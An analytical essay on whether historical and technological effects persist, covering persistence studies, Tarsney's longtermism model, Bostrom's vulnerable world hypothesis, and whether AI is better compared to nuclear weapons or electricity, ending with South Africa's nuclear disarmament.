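Voth had defended persistence research against an earlier version of this criticism, which Kelly published alone in 2019. He objected that Kelly had tested the simplest regression in each paper, before the researchers added their controls. One of those papers, by Sascha Becker and Ludger Woessmann, found higher literacy in the Protestant counties of nineteenth-century Prussia. Random noise did better than Protestantism in 56 percent of simulations with the simple regression, but in only 1 percent once Voth included the paper's full controls.

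Conley and Kelly largely meet this objection in their later work, because they chose regressions with full controls. The Prussian result then had a *p*-value of 0.12. The estimated effect fell by only about 16 percent, so the main change was in how certain it was.

Voth himself doubts some of the boldest claims. In 2010 Diego Comin, William Easterly and Erick Gong reported that places with more advanced technology in 1000 BC are richer today. Voth questions this finding because technology in 1000 BC was a poor guide to technology a thousand years later. Few people in those places today descend from the people who lived there then, and the researchers counted ocean crossing as a technology, which favoured Europe. When Conley and Kelly added simple geographical controls, the *p*-value for this study rose from 0.002 to 0.83. Under their full procedure it was 0.23.

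Dittmar's study of printing is not among the 30, but it could have the same problem, since towns near Mainz also shared neighbours, rivers and trade routes. His check on growth before printing gives some protection, but only against advantages already visible in the fifteenth century.

### What the review for *What We Owe the Future* found

Testing many outcomes and emphasising the best one can also mislead. Alesina and his colleagues studied five, including women's employment, ownership of firms and role in politics. The comparison based on which crops the land suits had a *p*-value of about 0.035 for women's employment. The chance that at least one of five independent tests would produce a *p*-value that low by chance is 1 − 0.965⁵, or about 0.16, and Sevilla no longer counts the result as significant.

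The plough also had almost no measurable effect on the employment of immigrants' daughters in the United States unless the analysis controlled for income. Controlling for income can create a false link, because the plough and women's work may both affect income. If the plough still affects women's work, Sevilla suspects that much of the effect comes through something in the countries themselves, and not only through what parents teach their children.

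Sevilla was more positive about the seven studies as a group, calling them moderate evidence that long-term effects exist. A rough average of the causal estimates implied that a historical difference of one standard deviation changes a modern outcome by about 0.11 standard deviations. This effect is small, and the estimate is probably still too high because Sevilla deliberately used the results that had best survived criticism.

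He thought the clearest case was a 2019 study by Jonathan Schulz and colleagues, which linked the medieval Western Church's influence on family structure to individualism today. But Conley and Kelly tested another regression from that study, which related individualism to the strength of kinship ties, and got a *p*-value of 0.28.

This literature also has few studies that find no lasting effect. Voth, for example, knows of no paper showing that places that persecuted witches have less equal attitudes to women today, although such a link would be natural to expect, and he suspects that it cannot be proven. If researchers looked for the link and gave up, they did not publish the result. The published studies therefore make persistence look more common than it is, though nobody knows by how much.

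### If someone else would have invented it

Dittmar compared cities that had printing presses with cities that did not. Such a comparison can show how a press affected a city, but even a perfect one would not show how Europe would have differed if Gutenberg had never developed his press. In the 1440s a goldsmith named Procopius Waldvogel was already teaching a method of "artificial writing" with metal letters in Avignon. If he or someone else would have developed a working press by 1470, Gutenberg brought printing forward by about twenty years, and most of what printing later did would have happened without him.

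There is a good deal of evidence that inventors are often replaceable. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for a telephone on the same day in 1876. Several physicists thought of a chain reaction within about a week of learning of fission. But such lists leave out inventions that were made only once, and many of the inventions they count as duplicates are less alike than they look.

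Bostrom generalises the point in his technological completion conjecture, which holds that continued research will eventually produce every important basic capability, such as flying or releasing nuclear energy. The conjecture can be true even if many particular machines are never built. Anders Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, points out that the number of possible machines grows exponentially with the number of parts, so nobody could build them all. He takes the conjecture to mean that an advanced civilisation could achieve any significant technological goal if it wanted to.

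If the conjecture is true, stopping one inventor cannot permanently prevent a capability, though the wait for it can be long. Charles Babbage envisioned a mechanical calculating machine in the 1820s, but most of it was not completed until 1991. Because a missing capability can always arrive later, no observation could refute the conjecture while research continues, and it rules out very little over the three or four centuries that matter here.

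Sandberg calls the conjecture "in a sense a denial of the path dependency of technology". Path dependence means that early accidents help determine where a process ends up, as with Arthur's competing technologies. The first technology in a market can attract users, set the standard, draw the most investment, and shape public attitudes and the law. People then build interests, habits and infrastructure around it, which is known as entrenchment.

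The QWERTY keyboard, economists' best-known example of a lasting accident, is weaker evidence than its fame suggests. In 1985 Paul David argued that typists still use QWERTY because early typewriter companies happened to adopt it and typists then learned it, although a better layout was available. Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis replied in 1990 that the evidence for the other layout's superiority was poor and came partly from its inventor, August Dvorak. If the layouts are about equally good, QWERTY shows that an accident can last for more than a century, but not that it did harm.

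Cities give stronger evidence. Voth describes a 2018 study in which Guy Michaels and Ferdinand Rauch compared towns in Britain and France after the fall of the Roman Empire. Urban life in Britain collapsed, and when towns grew again in the Middle Ages, people more often built them where ships could reach. French towns survived and mostly stayed on their Roman sites, even after water transport had become more important than Roman roads. Roman engineers' choices still affected where French people lived more than a thousand years later, while in Britain the collapse had undone many of those choices.

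The two ideas conflict less than they seem to, because the completion conjecture concerns which capabilities people will eventually have, while path dependence concerns which designs they use, where they put them and what they invent first. The order of invention can matter a great deal even if people eventually gain the same capabilities. Sandberg notes that there was no obvious reason long sea voyages had to come before vaccines. If vaccines had come first, they might have prevented the epidemics that killed much of the native population of the Americas, a loss that vaccines developed centuries later could not undo.

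Timing mattered for nuclear weapons too. Hahn and Strassmann discovered fission nine months before war began in Europe. If they or others had discovered it five years later, the war would probably have ended without atomic bombs, and governments would have first considered them in peacetime. It's impossible to say whether that would have gone better. Changing only the date of a discovery can have large effects when that date is close to a war, an epidemic or a treaty.

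### A model of how differences disappear

The collapse of Roman towns in Britain erased an earlier difference. The philosopher Christian Tarsney builds a model around such events in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*. Longtermism is the view that what people ought to do depends mainly on how their actions might affect the very distant future. Tarsney asks whether this view survives the objection that such effects are too hard to predict.

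Tarsney considers attempts to put the world into a better state in the hope that it will stay there. Later events can erase the difference such an attempt makes, either by destroying the better state or by bringing it about even if the attempt fails. He calls both kinds "exogenous nullifying events". If White was right that stirrups helped to create feudalism, the French National Assembly removed much of that effect in France when it abolished feudal privileges in 1789. An independent inventor is an example of the second kind, because the world then gets the technology with or without the first inventor.

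If nullifying events happen at random at a constant rate *r* a year, the chance that none has happened after *t* years is e^(−*rt*). Among many similar differences, about this share would survive. Over 300 years, about 5 percent (e^(−3)) would survive at *r* = 0.01, and about 74 percent (e^(−0.3)) at *r* = 0.001.

| Share of differences surviving | After 100 years | After 300 years | After 1,000 years |
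|---|---|---|---|
| *r* = 0.01 a year | 37% | 5% | less than 0.01% |
| *r* = 0.001 a year | 90% | 74% | 37% |
| *r* = 0.0001 a year | 99% | 97% | 90% |

Tarsney assumes a constant rate only for times more than a thousand years ahead, because the risks of the next few centuries may be unusual. The table uses his formula for a shorter period. His main example is preventing a catastrophe that would end civilisation, but he also means the model to cover lasting changes to political institutions and moral values.

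When an invention merely arrives earlier than it would have, the world is further along at every later date but not in a state it would otherwise never have reached. Tarsney therefore treats speeding up progress separately. If progress eventually levels off, as the completion conjecture suggests it might for basic capabilities, the earlier arrival stops making a difference once the world would have reached that level anyway, apart from the effects of whatever happened in the meantime.

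Whether to aim at the distant future depends on *r* and on how much is at stake. Tarsney compares two ways to spend a million dollars. Public health programmes in poor countries would add about 10,000 years of healthy life. For research on preventing pandemics, he makes the deliberately cautious assumption that it would raise the chance that civilisation survives the next thousand years by only 2 in 100 trillion.

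Suppose that civilisation stays on Earth and produces a constant value of *v* healthy years of life each year. The expected benefit of the research is then the added chance of survival, *p*, multiplied by *v*/*r*, because adding up *v*e^(−*rt*) over all future years gives *v*/*r*. With about six billion healthy years annually, the research does better than the health programmes only if

*r* < (2 × 10⁻¹⁴ × 6 × 10⁹) / 10,000 = 0.000000012 a year.

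This matches the threshold in Elliott Thornley's *Summary* of Tarsney's paper. At that rate, half of all differences would still remain after about 58 million years. A civilisation confined to one planet seems unlikely to be that stable, so under these assumptions the research is the worse option.

Other assumptions reverse the result. If people eventually settle other star systems, the volume they occupy grows with the cube of time, and the research is the better option whenever *r* is below about 0.000135. Tarsney thinks the true rate is probably lower than that but does not claim to have shown it. Even for a civilisation that stays on Earth, the threshold rises to about 0.006 if the research reduces the risk by 1 in 10 billion and the future world contains a hundred times as much value as today's. These two changes alone raise the threshold by a factor of 500,000, so the result depends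 heavily on numbers that nobody can measure.

Uncertainty about *r* makes the distant future count for more, because low values of *r* dominate the average chance of survival. If *r* is equally likely to be 0.01 or 0.001, the average chance of surviving for 1,000 years is about 18 percent, whereas using the average rate of 0.0055 would give only 0.4 percent. Thornley describes an extreme case in which someone gives tiny probabilities to space settlement, a very low *r* and an enormous future population. The expected value of the research is then more than a hundred billion times that of the health programmes, and almost all of it comes from outcomes that the person considers extremely unlikely.

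Tarsney concludes that someone who always maximises expected value, however small the probabilities, can answer the objection from unpredictability. For someone who distrusts choices based on tiny chances of astronomical benefits, the answer depends on facts about the future that remain unclear. His model requires a definite probability for every possibility that matters, so it does not address cluelessness.

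### Evidence about the rate

Most persistence studies compare one past date with one modern date, so they cannot show how an effect faded in between. Sevilla plotted the size of the effects in his seven studies against how long they had lasted and found no clear pattern. He concluded that it remains an open question whether historical influence stays constant or fades, and how quickly. Measuring the same outcome in the same places at several dates would give better evidence.

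Differences in national income can last for centuries. Voth reports that income per person in 1500 accounts for 20 percent of the variation between countries in 1998, a correlation of about 0.45. If the correlation faded at a constant rate, it fell by about 0.16 percent a year. But climate, coastlines and other fixed features keep recreating the same differences, so the effects of a single event probably fade faster. A 2002 study by Donald Davis and David Weinstein found that even the atomic bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki did not significantly change where economic activity in Japan took place in the long run.

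Attitudes can change faster than incomes. Alesina and Nicola Fuchs-Schündeln estimated in 2007 that the difference between East and West German views on redistribution would take one to two generations after reunification to disappear. They attributed the difference to communist rule, but parts of eastern Germany already voted more for communists before the Second World War. If the difference partly predates communist rule, their estimate of how fast it would disappear may also be wrong.

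Some effects do not follow the steady decay described by the formula e^(−*rt*). Ottoman armies devastated parts of Austria in 1529 and 1683. For most of the twentieth century, towns in those areas were no more right-wing than others. They became more right-wing after 2005, when a far-right party campaigned against Turkish membership of the European Union and revived the memory of the attacks. A researcher whose data ended in 2000 would have concluded that the effect had vanished, while one with only later data would have concluded that it had lasted without interruption for centuries.

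Historians could also estimate *r* by counting how often later events erased a lasting difference. If they followed such differences for a combined *T* years and saw none erased, they could be 95 percent confident only that *r* is below about 3/*T*. Showing that *r* is below 0.001 would take 3,000 years of observation, such as ten societies followed for 300 years each. The societies would have to be independent of one another, but neighbouring countries often go through the same wars, plagues and revolutions. The sample would also have to include places whose old technologies and customs left no trace, which are the places historians know least about.

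## General-purpose technologies compared with weapons of mass destruction

Most of the evidence that effects can last for centuries comes from ploughs, printing presses and towns. Whether it applies to nuclear weapons depends on how weapons differ from general-purpose technologies. A common argument is that the consequences of weapons are easier to foresee because a weapon has one function, so experts can calculate the worst direct harm it can do. On this view, nobody can list the effects of electricity or printing in advance, because people use them in countless ways, many of which depend on later inventions.

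### Blast and casualties

The argument works well for blast. The distance at which a nuclear explosion flattens a given type of building grows roughly with the cube root of the explosion's energy. A one-megaton bomb releases about 67 times as much energy as the Hiroshima bomb, so it flattens the same type of building about four times as far away.

The cube-root relationship between yield and blast radius also reduces the effect of mistakes. Before the Castle Bravo test of 1954, the designers calculated a yield of 6 megatons and allowed for anything from 4 to 8, but the bomb released 15 (Bostrom, 2019, *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*). Although the yield was 2.5 times what they had calculated, the blast reached only about 36 percent farther than a 6-megaton blast would have. The fallout was a worse surprise, poisoning people on islands downwind and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

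The number of people a weapon kills depends on how they behave as well as on physics. In May 1945 Oppenheimer guessed that an atomic bomb would kill about 20,000 people in a Japanese city, assuming that they took shelter. Few people in Hiroshima did, and between 70,000 and 140,000 had died by the end of the year. British officials, by contrast, overestimated the deaths from German bombing. In 1937 they extrapolated from a few air raids in the First World War and expected sixty days of bombing to kill 600,000 people. German bombs and rockets killed about 60,000 British civilians in all of the Second World War.

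Experts can also leave out a direct effect of a weapon. The sociologist Lynn Eden found in *Whole World on Fire* (2004) that American war planners calculated blast damage for decades but ignored fire, which usually destroys a wider area than blast when a nuclear weapon is large. The death toll from a contagious biological weapon depends on how far infected people travel and how soon doctors notice the outbreak, so nobody can calculate the worst case with confidence, even if the weapon has only one function.

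### The political effects of the bomb

A technology can surprise people by having many uses, or by having a few uses that change how states treat one another. Ding and Dafoe (2021) make this distinction in *Engines of Power*, a study of how general-purpose technologies affect military power. Nuclear fission had few military applications, mainly the bomb, but these interacted with the strategies of rival states in many unpredictable ways.

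One example is whether nuclear weapons make a crisis more dangerous. According to Bostrom, American war plans before the mid-1960s leaned much more towards striking the Soviet arsenal first than later plans did. Many strategists believe that crises became more stable once each side was sure it could strike back after an attack, mainly because missile submarines were nearly impossible to find. Keeping bombers constantly in the air also protected weapons from attack, but it was expensive and made accidents more likely. Missiles in hardened silos could survive an attack if there were enough of them, but that many missiles could also threaten the other side's arsenal.

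Someone in 1945 who knew exactly what a nuclear bomb would do to a city would also have had to predict how well navies could hide submarines twenty years later to foresee its long-run consequences. Forecasters could not rely on averages either, as they can with road deaths, because a handful of leaders made the decisions. The argument that a weapon's consequences are easier to foresee than a general-purpose technology's holds for much of what the weapon destroys when someone uses it, but not for whether governments will use it or how having it will change their behavior.

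### How electricity changed armies

Around 1900 many people expected electricity to produce a weapon that would win wars by itself. Richard Gatling, who invented the Gatling gun, imagined an electrical machine that could kill whole armies at the flip of a switch and so bring peace. In 1911 an American magazine predicted that waves of electricity would replace guns and explosives by 1950. In the 1930s the British Air Ministry asked the physicist Robert Watson-Watt to investigate rumours of a German death ray. He thought such a weapon unlikely and worked instead on detecting aircraft with radio waves, which led to Britain's radar.

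Ding and Dafoe show that electricity changed armed forces mostly through smaller uses. In 1870 the French used searchlights to watch the Prussians besieging Paris, and the Prussian army had used the telegraph to mobilise quickly. By 1914 about half the ships in the British battle fleet each had a central control point from which their guns could be fired together. During the First World War, British radio operators tracked German submarines and code-breakers read German messages.

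Electricity also acted indirectly, by raising factory output. Britain had 154 military aircraft in August 1914 and was building them at a rate of 30,000 a year by the end of the war. Ding and Dafoe attribute this increase to cheap electricity, though they do not separate its contribution from those of government spending and a larger workforce.

These changes were slow. The British fleet had radio in 1900, but the German air force did not have a full set of radio equipment until 1938. The US Navy took about fifteen years to make full use of radio, partly because captains had been in full command at sea and disliked a device that let officials on land give them orders. Submarines, which had far fewer uses, spread faster. The first modern one entered American service in 1900, and every leading navy had a substantial fleet of them by 1913.

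Ding and Dafoe conclude that people could foresee very little of electricity's effect on war. They show that the effect was broad and slow, but their evidence about foresight is weaker, because many of the failed predictions come from magazines and inventors with something to promote. The American naval officer Bradley Fiske predicted in 1886 that every warship and fort would soon have a complete electrical system running its lights and motors, and he was broadly right. But in 1904 he wrote that radio had "no military usefulness whatever".

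The submarine surprised people too, despite its narrow purpose. Early in 1914 Admiral John Fisher warned that Germany would use submarines to sink merchant ships without warning. Winston Churchill, the minister in charge of the navy, agreed that submarines could do this but did not believe that a civilised power would ever use them that way. Germany began a year later, and its submarine campaign helped bring the United States into the war.

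### Features that matter for foresight and control

The two classes differ in more than their number of uses. The table compares two kinds of weapon of mass destruction with electricity and with synthetic ammonia, which is harder to classify.

| | Nuclear weapons | Biological weapons | Electricity | Synthetic ammonia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Destruction and threat | Destruction and threat | Almost any task that needs power | Mainly fertiliser and explosives |
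| Users | Nine governments | A few governments and groups, mostly in secret | Billions of people | Farmers and chemical firms worldwide |
| Benefits lost by restriction | Deterrence, if it works | Few, unless the rules also hinder medical research | Most of modern life | Food for billions of people |
| Scarce inputs | Plutonium or highly enriched uranium | Few besides germs and skill | None that a ban could target | None, but factories are large |
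| Detection | Fairly easy | Hard | Easy, because people use it openly | Factories are easy to find, but their product can go to either use |
| Timing of harm | Mostly in one event | An outbreak lasting weeks or longer | Slow, for example through pollution from power stations | Both sudden and slow |

Biological weapons are hard to place in this comparison because they have the same purpose as nuclear weapons but need few scarce inputs and are hard to detect. American aircraft picked up radioactive dust from the first Soviet nuclear test within days. The Soviet biological weapons programme employed tens of thousands of people, many of them in supposedly civilian laboratories, yet Western governments learned how large it was only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. A rule that works for nuclear weapons because inspectors can track uranium may therefore fail for biological weapons, even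 though diplomats class both as weapons of mass destruction.

Mistakenly restricting a general-purpose technology also does more damage than mistakenly restricting a weapon. If a government gives up a weapon that would have done little harm, it loses at most the weapon's military value, whereas banning electricity in 1890 for fear of electrical weapons would have prevented electric lighting, motors and eventually computers. Restricting a general-purpose technology therefore requires a more reliable forecast of harm than restricting a weapon does.

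The two classes also differ in what a country needs to benefit from them. North Korea built nuclear weapons through a concentrated programme despite its poor economy. An army needs engineers, factories and power stations throughout the economy to gain much from electricity. The Russian military pioneered the jamming of enemy radio in 1904, but Russia took until 1930 to produce as much electricity per person as Britain had in 1910, and its armed forces fell behind. Ding and Dafoe use this case to dispute the view that commercial technologies spread quickly and so narrow the gap between strong and weak militaries. A forecaster should therefore not assume that every country that can buy a general-purpose technology will gain equally from it.

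### Synthetic ammonia

In 1909 the German chemist Fritz Haber showed that nitrogen from the air would combine with hydrogen under high pressure to make ammonia (N₂ + 3H₂ → 2NH₃). Carl Bosch led the engineers at the chemical firm BASF who turned this into an industrial process, and their first factory opened in 1913. Most crops cannot take the nitrogen they need from the air, but ammonia supplies it in a form they can use. Chemists can also convert ammonia into nitric acid, which they need to make TNT and most other military explosives.

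The main benefit of the Haber-Bosch process, fertiliser made with nitrogen from the air, was foreseen unusually well. In 1898 the British chemist William Crookes warned that wheat harvests would fall short of demand within a few decades, because farmers relied on natural nitrate from Chile that would run out. He called on chemists to take nitrogen from the air instead. Jan Willem Erisman and colleagues estimated in 2008 that fertiliser from the process fed about 48 percent of the world's people.

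The military use was also predictable from the chemistry, since Wilhelm Ostwald had patented a way to turn ammonia into nitric acid in 1902. The effect on the First World War was much harder to predict. The British navy cut Germany off from Chilean nitrate in 1914, and the German army had stocks for only a short war. BASF was producing nitrate from ammonia on a large scale by May 1915. Without this nitrate, Germany would probably have run out of explosives long before 1918. To foresee that, someone in 1909 would have had to predict the war, the blockade and that neither side would win quickly.

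Ammonia also causes both sudden and gradual harm. In 2020, about 2,750 tonnes of ammonium nitrate, which is made from ammonia, exploded in the port of Beirut and killed more than 200 people. Fertiliser runoff feeds algae in rivers and seas, and when the algae decay they use up the oxygen that fish need. This now creates a large dead zone in the northern Gulf of Mexico every summer.

Ammonia's consequences spread so far because billions of people eat the food it helps to grow, and because the factories opened a year before a world war. The number of uses cannot explain the spread, since ammonia has only a few important ones. Ammonia also supports von Neumann's point that useful and harmful techniques are hard to separate, because the same factories can supply both farms and armies. If a government in 1909 had foreseen the explosives and banned the process, it would have prevented the fertiliser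 too.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Ammonia did great good as well as harm, but a future invention might be far more heavily weighted towards harm. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey, meaning mixed or moderately harmful. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

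Bostrom argues that a black ball is conceivable by imagining a world where nuclear weapons are easy to make. Real ones need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very difficult to produce. In the imagined world, Szilard finds that anyone can cause a nuclear explosion with some glass, a piece of metal and a battery. Secrecy would eventually fail because other scientists would make the same discovery, and governments could not remove glass and metal from the world. Some people would destroy cities out of hatred, for ransom or merely to see what happened. Before the 1930s, nobody could have known that nuclear weapons would be hard to make.

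Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that, if technological development continues, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world changes how it governs itself. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's people, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade. He argues that states cannot currently reliably stop individuals from doing things that almost everyone condemns, and that the world has no dependable way to solve global problems that require cooperation. He also argues that people's motives vary so much that a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

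He describes four ways in which a technology could cause such devastation:

- Individuals or small groups can easily cause mass destruction, as in the imagined world of easy nuclear weapons (type 1).
- Powerful states have strong reasons to use a destructive technology, for example because whichever side strikes first will survive (type 2a).
- A great many people each gain from a slightly harmful action, and the combined effect is devastating (type 2b). Bostrom's example is a much more severe form of global warming.
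- People go ahead because they believe a technology's benefits outweigh its risks, but it has a hidden and catastrophic flaw (type 0).

A general-purpose technology can be dangerous even when nobody uses it as a weapon. In the warming example, the danger comes from ordinary people burning fuel for everyday purposes.

When individuals can cause mass destruction, the number of people with access matters more than almost anything else. Suppose one person in a million would use a weapon of mass destruction. If a random thousand people can make one, the chance that at least one of them is willing to use it is about 0.1 percent. If ten million can, the chance is over 99.99 percent, and halving the share of willing people lowers it only to about 99.3 percent. Bostrom therefore expects little from trying to change people's motives, except where a few states or laboratories control the technology.

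Bostrom's picture of the urn also depends on how much people can foresee. He wants researchers to slow down dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones, but they could not choose between them if nobody could tell a ball's colour before drawing it. He therefore supposes that the balls also differ in texture, which gives a clue to colour. Sometimes the clue is clear, as with research on using lasers to enrich uranium, which he advises against because it would make a material already known to be dangerous easier to produce. It is hard to say what the clue would have been for a technology like the computer in 1950.

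### Surveillance and its critics

Bostrom considers four general remedies: restricting technological development, changing people's motives, policing that can stop almost any attack before it happens, and global governance strong enough to make states cooperate. He thinks ending all invention would be unrealistic and itself a catastrophe, though avoiding particular lines of research can make sense. He argues that only policing and global governance could protect against most of the dangers, and that some dangers would require both.

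For the policing, he imagines everyone wearing a tag around the neck that continuously records sound and video. Computers would watch for suspicious activity and alert officers, who could question the wearer or send police. He estimates that, at $140 per person a year, this would cost less than 1 percent of world output. (At market exchange rates it would have been slightly more than 1 percent in 2019.)

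Bostrom himself lists serious dangers. Surveillance could help dictators prevent rebellion, let a majority force its views on everyone else, and make people afraid to say anything unusual. A bad world government might be impossible to replace. Better surveillance at home would do little to stop states from attacking one another, and could make wars worse by giving governments more control over their people.

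Wrongly flagging innocent people is another problem. Bostrom suggests that, after attackers had destroyed a few cities, the public would probably support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. If one person in a million is a plotter, the world's eight billion people include about 8,000 plotters. A system that caught all of them but wrongly flagged one innocent person in a thousand would flag eight million by mistake, or a thousand for every plotter. To meet Bostrom's ratio, it could wrongly flag only one in ten thousand.

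A commenter on *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, fairly points out that critics often misread Bostrom, who calls mass surveillance necessary only if a particular kind of dangerous invention appears. But Bostrom also argues that such a system would take many years to build, while warning of the danger might come only hours or days ahead. Governments might therefore have to build it before knowing whether they needed it, risking lasting tyranny to guard against a danger of unknown probability.

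In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023), the physicist Michael Nielsen takes the hypothesis seriously but doubts that anyone can test it in the usual way, because it concerns all possible future technologies. His rough opposite, the "Friendly World Hypothesis", is that people are extremely unlikely to discover anything that makes the end of civilisation nearly inevitable, even if governments stay as they are. He thinks many technology enthusiasts assume this without arguing for it.

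One argument that catastrophes are hard to cause is that otherwise one would already have happened by accident. Nielsen replies that accidents produce only a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements of matter, while people who understand the science can search deliberately. He also calculates that electricity with the energy of a thousand tons of TNT would cost only about $50,000, so energy is not what makes nuclear weapons expensive. His calculation shows that cheap destruction is not absurd, but not that an easy method exists.

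The economist Robin Hanson, in a blog post also called *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, is more sceptical. He has not seen any data showing that small groups are becoming able to do more damage, whether with bombs, poison, germs or computer hacking. He also worries that planning around very unlikely extremes leads to bad policy. The 1995 nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway somewhat supports his doubts, because the Japanese cult behind it, Aum Shinrikyo, had trained scientists and a great deal of money but killed only about a dozen people. However, the lack of a trend is weaker evidence against a single future discovery, since no trend in explosives before 1938 pointed to fission.

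Nielsen shares the fear of surveillance and cites the East German secret police, but he asks whether a better system is possible. Secret services have usually designed surveillance to benefit governments, with little outside oversight. He proposes looking for "provably beneficial surveillance", with strong guarantees that it would protect privacy and liberty while detecting catastrophic threats. Nobody has yet designed such a system, and its effects on a society over generations are at least as hard to predict as the inventions it is supposed to guard against.

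### Comparisons between AI and nuclear weapons

Writers on artificial intelligence disagree about whether it is more like nuclear weapons or electricity. Hatz reviewed 43 works that use nuclear history to draw lessons for governing AI. The usual justification for the comparison is that both technologies came from scientific breakthroughs, have peaceful and harmful uses, and could shift power between states. Many of these writers also believe that advanced AI could do harm on a scale for which nuclear weapons are the closest precedent.

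Critics object that nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, while AI is general-purpose. AI is also software, which is harder to monitor than uranium and changes faster. Private companies lead its development, whereas governments controlled nuclear technology from early on. AI has also not prompted a shared view of its danger comparable to the reaction to Hiroshima.

Hatz accepts these differences but argues that we can learn from them by making the comparison. For example, many people have proposed an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Anyone designing such an agency would have to decide what its inspectors should count. Several of the works Hatz reviewed suggest advanced computer chips, which are physical objects that only a few companies can make.

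Unlike uranium, chips give off no radiation, so they are harder to find. Controlling chips also does nothing about a trained model that its developer has already released. Even so, Mauricio Baker thinks that checking compliance with an AI treaty could become about as manageable as it was for nuclear treaties, if governments concentrate on chips and develop the methods early.

Dan Hendrycks and colleagues adapted the nuclear concept of mutual assured destruction, in which neither side attacks because both would be destroyed, into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction". They argue that states could deter a rival from seeking dominance through superintelligent AI by threatening to sabotage its project. The parallel is weak because a threat of sabotage works only if states can see what a rival's AI project is doing and reach it in time, whereas nuclear deterrence became more stable when each side knew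 that the other's submarines would survive an attack.

Other works combine nuclear history with another comparison. Eoghan Stafford and colleagues modelled competition in AI as an arms race with some features of a patent race. In their model, spending more on safety can increase the danger, because it encourages competitors to deploy less mature systems sooner. This effect would have been harder to foresee from a pure arms race model or from the history of electricity.

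According to Boudreaux and colleagues, the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance. They also say the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible once both superpowers were vulnerable and wanted to stop more countries from getting the bomb. They think a similar agreement on AI is unlikely until the major powers agree on what would make AI competition stable. Hatz adds that failed proposals such as the Baruch Plan make it easier to discuss equally ambitious ideas today.

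Hatz's reply successfully answers critics who think that a comparison is useless unless the two things are alike. It helps less in choosing between comparisons, because people could also learn from the differences between AI and cars. Hatz looked only for works that drew on nuclear history and made recommendations about AI, so her sample consists of writers who had already found the comparison useful. Her review describes how they used it but cannot show whether it led to better advice than another comparison would have.

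### Comparisons between AI and electricity

Ding and Dafoe argued in 2021 that electricity was the better guide to AI's military effects. They thought discussion had focused too much on particular applications, such as autonomous weapons, and too little on the possibility that AI would make whole economies more productive. They also doubted that AI would transform armies quickly or let weaker powers overtake the United States.

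In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that AI is like electricity and the internet, which transformed societies but remained under human control. They expected its effects to take decades, because organisations have to change how they work before they benefit, as factory owners did with electric motors. They opposed policies modelled on nuclear non-proliferation because they thought these would be hard to enforce and would concentrate AI in a few companies, whose failures could then harm everyone. They preferred policies that would make societies better able to withstand attacks and accidents.

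The case for waiting to see which harms AI causes depends partly on how fast it spreads. Electricity spread slowly because people had to build power stations, lay cables and replace machines, but a company can send new software to millions of users in a day. If AI spreads much faster, societies will have less time to adapt, which would weaken the case for waiting without making AI a weapon. Electricity is also a poor guide to the worst accidents AI could cause, because no failure of a dynamo could have threatened a whole country.

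Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, compares AI with nuclear technology for its potential catastrophes, with the Industrial Revolution for its effect on work, and with personal computers, the internet and mobile phones for how it spreads. He expects AI's typical effects to be predictable and manageable but thinks extreme outcomes could be unlike anything before. He suggests testing whether the familiar pattern still holds by checking whether simple trends continue to predict AI performance and whether laws and job markets adapt within years.

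He takes some comfort from how past societies eventually absorbed disruptive changes, including printing, the Black Death and nuclear weapons. This is weak evidence about catastrophes, because nobody would be left to record one that ended civilisation. His distinction between typical and extreme effects is more useful, because forecasters can be right about the typical effects and still be badly wrong about the extreme ones.

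AI has features of both general-purpose technologies and weapons of mass destruction. Like electricity, it has very many users who would lose a great deal if governments restricted it heavily. Training the most advanced models requires scarce chips in large data centres. Governments can find these data centres more easily than software, somewhat as they can find uranium enrichment plants, though running a finished model takes far less equipment. Harm from AI could build up slowly, for example through lost jobs, or come in a single event, such as an attack with a pathogen designed with the help of AI.

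Whether AI is better compared to electricity or to nuclear weapons depends on what someone wants to predict. A hospital planning how to reorganise around AI can learn more from factories that replaced steam engines with electric motors. Nuclear inspections, including the ones that failed, are more useful to diplomats checking whether a rival is secretly training a dangerous model.

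## Whether the spread of a technology can be undone

People who misjudge a technology at the start may still be able to withdraw it later, depending on what has spread: the objects themselves, the scarce materials needed to make them, the knowledge of how to make them, or society's dependence on them. A country can scrap its bombs and keep the uranium, or give up both while its engineers remember how to make more. In *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, Ritchie (2023) similarly treats a nuclear weapons complex as a network of materials, skills, meanings and institutions, and argues that making disarmament hard to reverse means taking the whole network apart.

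The spread of a technology is irreversible, as the term is used here, if nobody concerned would make the sacrifices needed to undo it. Whether it is irreversible therefore depends on what people want as well as on what is physically possible.

### Five attempts at reversal

South Africa is the only country that has built nuclear weapons and then given them all up. It had six bombs and part of a seventh when President F. W. de Klerk ended the programme. By 1991 technicians had taken the bombs apart and melted down the uranium, and officials had destroyed most of the design documents. De Klerk made this public in 1993, and international inspectors found the records consistent with his account.

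South Africa's nuclear material and skills outlasted its bombs. The country kept roughly 220 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, enough for several weapons. In 2004 police found equipment for a secret Libyan enrichment plant in a factory south of Johannesburg, and one of the businessmen involved had earlier supplied South Africa's own programme. But the government has shown no sign of wanting a bomb again. Cuban troops had left Angola, the Cold War was over, and no part of the country's defence relied on nuclear weapons.

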